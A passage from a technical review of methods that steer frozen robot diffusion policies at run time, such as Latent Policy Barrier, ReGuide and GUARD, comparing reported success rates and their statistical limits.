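4. Otherwise, the software adjusts the chunk during the last 10 of its 100 noise-removal steps. In each of these steps, a learned dynamics model predicts the latent state that the unfinished chunk would lead to. The gradient of that state's δ shows how to change the chunk so that the robot ends up closer to a demonstration.

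Sun and Song trained the dynamics model on the demonstrations plus 150 to 270 runs by partly trained versions of the policy, because the model has to predict what happens when the robot leaves the demonstrated path. Nobody had to label these runs, and even the failed ones were useful. The base policy learned only from the demonstrations. When the researchers trained a policy on all the runs as well, success on a task called Transport fell from 68% to 60%.

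The table gives success rates in percent for five simulated tasks. In Square, the robot fits a square nut over a peg. In Transport, one arm passes a hammer to the other, and in Tool Hang, the robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The middle column gives the results for a policy retrained on the demonstrations plus the successful runs.

| Task | Base policy | Retrained on successful runs | Latent Policy Barrier |
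|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| Transport | 68 | 79 | 85 |
| Tool Hang | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 51 | 59 | 65 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65 | 71 | 75 |

Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so a difference of five or six points could be chance. On a real robot that had to thread a belt around two pulleys, success rose from 22 to 30 out of 40 attempts.

Sun and Song also tested a published policy for placing a cup on a saucer, with the wrist camera initially pointed away from both objects. In one recorded run, the base policy kept moving the robot the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With guidance, the robot tilted the camera down until the cup and saucer came into view, and the base policy could then complete the task.

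The distance to the nearest demonstration is itself a proxy score, and measuring it badly can make guidance worse than none. When Sun and Song measured distances with an encoder trained to reproduce images, success on Square fell from 56% without guidance to 47%. That encoder has to store everything in the picture, including details irrelevant to the task.

Optimising the chunk directly by gradient descent, without the base policy's generation process, also removed most of the benefit. It gave 73% on Transport and 26% on Tool Hang, compared with 85% and 39% for guidance. The resulting chunk may be outside the training data of both the policy and the dynamics model, so the prediction used to choose it is unreliable.

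### Too close and too far

Other groups have found smaller gains from this method. Lin and colleagues ran it 2,500 times on each of three tasks. The success rate fell from 56.3% to 56.1% on Square, rose from 46.6% to 48.4% on Transport, and stayed at 3.1% on Tool Hang. Their base policies differed from Sun and Song's, most visibly on Tool Hang, where Sun and Song's base policy had succeeded 27% of the time.

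Lin and colleagues argue that this kind of correction can fail both close to the demonstrations and far from them. Close to the demonstrations, the base policy's action is usually right already, but the robot's state almost never matches a recorded one exactly, so the distance is rarely zero and its gradient still changes the chunk. The nearest recorded state may also belong to another stage of the task that looks similar. Far from the demonstrations, the dynamics model is extrapolating, and its gradient may point in a useless direction.

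Their own version of the guidance therefore has two thresholds. It also divides the demonstrations into successive phases and compares the predicted state only with typical states from the current phase. On Transport, the software guided the chunk only if the predicted distance fell between the median and the 90th percentile of the distances for demonstrated states in that phase. Above the upper threshold, where the robot has drifted farthest, it gets no correction.

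Guidance raised success on Transport by 4.4 points with both thresholds and by 1.4 points with the lower threshold alone. Each gain has a standard error of about two points, so it is plausible but not established that adding the upper threshold helps.

The toy example from the second section shows why early correction is easier. A steady push of 0.25 drives the robot out of the band in which the policy corrects its own offset. At the edge of the band, the policy still supplies a correction of 0.2, so guidance needs to add only 0.05 to hold the robot there. Outside the band, where the dynamics model is least reliable, the policy supplies no correction, so guidance needs more than 0.25 to bring the robot back, which is more than five times as much.

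### Using real observations to correct the predictions

After every chunk, the robot's cameras show what actually happened, so the software can measure how wrong the last prediction was. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, use this error to correct the next prediction while leaving the dynamics model frozen. Their update amounts to a running average of past errors:

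new correction = (1 − k) · old correction + k · (observed state − model's prediction)

The software adds the correction to the model's prediction for every candidate chunk. Suppose the model always predicts 2 units too little along some direction, and k is 0.5. The correction starts at 0 and grows to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 over the next three decisions, so the remaining error shrinks from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

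An and colleagues prove that the remaining error vanishes if the model's own error settles to a constant. In manipulation, the model's error may not stay constant for long. A correction built up while the arm moves freely could be wrong as soon as the gripper touches a drawer handle.

The second part of their method gives more weight to the components of the latent state that depend on the robot's actions. Lighting and background can change the distance to a demonstration, but the robot's actions can't change them. To find the weights, the researchers ran the dynamics model from the same state with many demonstrated actions and measured how much each component of its prediction varied.

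In tests that started the robot in unusual arm positions, the base policy succeeded 40% of the time across seven simulated tasks, uncorrected guidance 43%, and the full method 52%. A version of guidance reached 45% when its dynamics model was also trained on extra policy runs, as in Latent Policy Barrier. Compared with the base policy, uncorrected guidance lowered success on two tasks, from 27% to 22% on Tool Hang and from 26% to 21% on a tabletop task.

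On a real arm, with 20 trials for each success rate, the full method raised success from 40% to 80% when picking up a peach and from 20% to 70% when opening a drawer. From ordinary starting positions, it added only five percentage points on each task.

Better predictions did not always produce better actions. An accurate prediction helps only if moving toward the nearest demonstrated state is the right thing to do. On Square, feedback cut the average squared prediction error by 73%, but without the weighting the robot succeeded 40% of the time, the same as with uncorrected guidance. On Transport and Tool Hang, feedback alone raised success from 46% to 54% and from 22% to 32%. In a wider test of four LIBERO tasks, the full method reduced prediction error by 48% under changed lighting and raised success by 4.5 points. Under changed starting positions, it reduced the error by only 19% but raised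 success by 9.9 points.

### Learning where the policy fails

A policy can fail often even in familiar states. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (Attarian, Vyse and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a wall through a wide gap or a narrow one. The demonstrations are split evenly between the two gaps, so distance to the nearest demonstration doesn't favor either. But the agent's position is slightly noisy at run time, and the base policy often hits the wall at the narrow gap. It succeeded in 59% of 1,000 runs.

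The researchers trained a small classifier on those runs to predict from a state, an action and the time step whether a run would succeed. Choosing the best of 30 candidates with this classifier raised success to 90%. More runs went through the wide gap, and the paths through both gaps bunched more tightly. The classifier thus reduced the agent's deviations without measuring distance from the demonstrations.

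Engineers usually evaluate a policy before they deploy it, so recordings of its successes and failures often exist already. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, Attarian and colleagues trained scorers on 60 recorded attempts per task and used them to choose the best of ten candidates. Success rates rose by 25 to 80 percentage points, over 20 trials per method.

They trained an alternative scorer that predicts how soon the run will succeed. A chunk executed k steps before success gets a target of γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1, and every chunk from a failed run gets 0. On the longest real task, capping a pen, this scorer did much better than the classifier. On 11 simulated tasks that π0.5 had not been trained on, the same kind of scorer raised the model's average success from 25.5% to 56.3% with best-of-ten and to 75.3% with gradient guidance. The simulated tasks required far more data,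 at 3,000 runs per task.

The recordings have to come from the policy that the scorer will guide. Attarian and colleagues trained two base policies for Transport, one on demonstrations from skilled operators and one on demonstrations of mixed quality. When they guided the mixed-quality policy with the gradient of a classifier trained on the skilled policy's runs, success fell from 56.6% to 13.6%. The reverse swap lowered the skilled policy's success from 81.1% to 27.9%. Best-of-ten with the swapped classifier changed success by less than three points in either direction, probably because the robot still executed only chunks from its own policy.

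This fits the earlier argument that a useful scorer must estimate what will happen if this particular policy continues. It also points to a weakness, because Attarian and colleagues never retrain the scorer on guided runs, so it has little data about states the unguided policy seldom reached.

Success labels apply to whole runs, even though most chunks in a failed run are harmless. PPGuide, the method by Wang and colleagues described in the second section, tries to find the chunks that affected the outcome. A network takes an entire run as input, gives each chunk a weight, and predicts success or failure from the weighted average. After training, the software labels heavily weighted chunks as relevant to success or failure and the rest as irrelevant. Irrelevant chunks outnumber each of the two relevant groups by more than ten to one. The smaller classifier that guides the robot then learns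 from these labels. The method needs no dynamics model.

A chunk with a large weight helps to predict the outcome but may not have caused it. If the apple has already rolled off the table, a chunk that closes the gripper on empty air strongly predicts failure, but avoiding that chunk would not change the outcome. The labels are most useful if the network gives weight to the earlier chunk that knocked the apple away.

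### Adding recoveries to the training data

Run-time guidance has to correct the same mistake again in every episode. Lin and colleagues' ReGuide instead uses guidance to produce training data:

1. Run the current policy with the two-threshold guidance.
2. Keep only the runs that complete the task.
3. Add them to the training data, then either fine-tune the current policy or train a new one from scratch.
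4. Repeat with the improved policy.

A successful guided run can contain a small drift and the actions that corrected it, much like the human takeovers in Moletta and colleagues' work. But ReGuide needs only a success-or-failure signal at the end of each run, not a person to steer the robot.

The table gives success rates in percent. The two middle columns show policies trained from scratch on the demonstrations plus the same number of runs, with and without guidance. The last column shows the best result after further training rounds.

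| Task | Base policy | Guidance only | Unguided runs added | Guided runs added | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Square | 56.3 | 58.4 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Transport | 46.6 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Tool Hang | 3.1 | 3.8 | not tested | 16.6 | 24.0 |

Guidance by itself added at most five points, while training on guided runs added 13 to 22. On the first three tasks, training on unguided runs instead would have produced roughly half of that gain. The rest seems to come from what guidance added to the data.

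Adding more data eventually stopped helping. In the second round of fine-tuning on Square, success reached 71.2% with 150 guided runs in total, then fell to 65.8% with 180. Lin and colleagues suggest that one cause of the slowdown is the dynamics model, which they trained on the original policy's runs and never updated. As the policy improves, it visits states that are less common in that model's training data.

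Some of the variation may also be due to chance in training. On Transport, the second round gave 66.4% with 15 guided runs, 56.6% with 25 and 66.8% with 40. The standard error of about one point on each figure covers only variation across the 2,500 test episodes of a single trained network. Training the same network again might change the result by much more, in which case choosing the best of several results would make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

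ReGuide also depends on the robot succeeding sometimes. At a success rate of 3.8%, collecting 20 successful runs of Tool Hang takes about 520 attempts. Lin and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where extra attempts require only computing time. They did not test how a retrained policy responds when a reward pushes it away from the demonstrations again.

### When reward and familiarity conflict

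Kang and colleagues' Hopper stood still under a strict limit on unfamiliar states. Similarly, when Sun and Song set the threshold in Latent Policy Barrier so low that guidance acted most of the time, the robot could stop making progress. On Tool Hang, it got stuck while inserting the hook into the base. Lin and colleagues' phases reduce this problem by replacing the target states when the robot seems ready for the next phase, but if the robot never gets that far, its current target still keeps it in place.

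Returning to familiar states can also be the wrong goal. If someone puts a vase in the path that every demonstrator took to the apple, the robot has to leave that path, and a score that favors familiar states will steer it into the vase.

Most of the methods above leave this conflict unresolved because each scores only one of the two goals at run time. Latent Policy Barrier, Lin and colleagues' guidance, and the feedback method score familiarity, while PPGuide and Attarian and colleagues' scorers score success. ReGuide uses both, but at different times. It guides the robot by familiarity, then uses success to select which runs to train on.

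Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, put both goals into one value function. Their anomaly detector learns from the demonstrations how typical an observation is and gives unfamiliar observations a high score U. The reward for each step is

reward = standardised task success − standardised log U(next state)

where standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation in the base policy's runs. Critics learn the discounted sum of future rewards, and their gradient guides the frozen policy. The gradient can therefore steer away from a chunk that looks harmless now but leads to unfamiliar states later. Kang and colleagues' measure also looked ahead, but it used the worst future state instead of a sum.

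Gupta and colleagues add the two parts with equal weight, so the standardisation sets the trade-off between them and engineers have no weight to tune. If a share p of the recorded steps are successful, the standard deviation of the success signal is √(p(1 − p)), and a successful step scores 1/√(p(1 − p)) more than an unsuccessful one. That difference is 2 units when half the steps are successful and about 10 when only 1% are. In the second case, ignoring the discount, one successful step makes up for ten steps that are each a standard deviation less familiar. The rarer success was in the base policy's runs, the more unfamiliarity a successful step can offset in the combined reward.

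The main tests used a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, turn a pen, hammer a nail and open a door. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Guidance | Door | Average of four tasks | Average with noise added to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 60 | 41 |
| Task reward only | 21 | 66 | 50 |
| Familiarity only | 52 | 72 | 52 |
| Both | 95 | 96 | 80 |

On the door task, guidance by the task reward alone lowered success by 16 points, and adding the familiarity reward turned that loss into a gain of 58 points. This suggests that drift had caused the loss, but the critics may instead have learned better with the familiarity reward. The task reward stays the same until the door is open, which makes it hard to learn from, while the familiarity reward gives the critics information at every step.

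The familiarity-only row does not settle the question either, because that method has no value function to look ahead with and was trained only on demonstrations. Testing a value function trained on the familiarity reward alone would show how much the combination adds, but Gupta and colleagues do not report that test.

The familiarity measurements for GUARD cover only successful episodes. Averaged over the four tasks without added noise, a separate anomaly score fell from 38.5 for the base policy to 3.2 with GUARD, so successful runs stayed much closer to the demonstrations. But in the ball-moving task with noisy actions, success rose from 45% to 79% while the average anomaly score rose from 25 to 62. The average of 62 is very uncertain, and the two averages cover different kinds of episodes. If the base policy succeeds only when it happens to stay close to the demonstrations, its successes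 will look familiar. A guided robot that drifts, recovers and then succeeds adds an unfamiliar run to its average, so a higher anomaly score among successes can be a sign of better recovery.

The combination requires a lot of practice. For each simulated task, Gupta and colleagues collected 800 episodes from the base policy and then 3,600 more with guidance, updating the critics as they went. In the hammer task, the robot succeeded much less often when the critics were trained without the second stage.

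For three tests on a real robot hand holding a screwdriver, all this practice took place in simulation, with about 7,100 episodes per task. At 40 seconds each, the length of the demonstrations, each task's episodes would have taken about 79 hours on a real hand. GUARD raised successes from 4 to 12 out of 20 trials when the hand had to keep turning the screwdriver, and from 14 to 19 when it had to bring the screwdriver upright below the palm.

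With the palm facing up, successes fell from 6 to 2 out of 20, and the hand dropped the screwdriver four times instead of once. Chance may have contributed to these differences because the numbers are small. Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline to a twist of the screwdriver that was common on the real hand but rare in the simulator, so the critics were trained on very few examples of the failure they were supposed to prevent.
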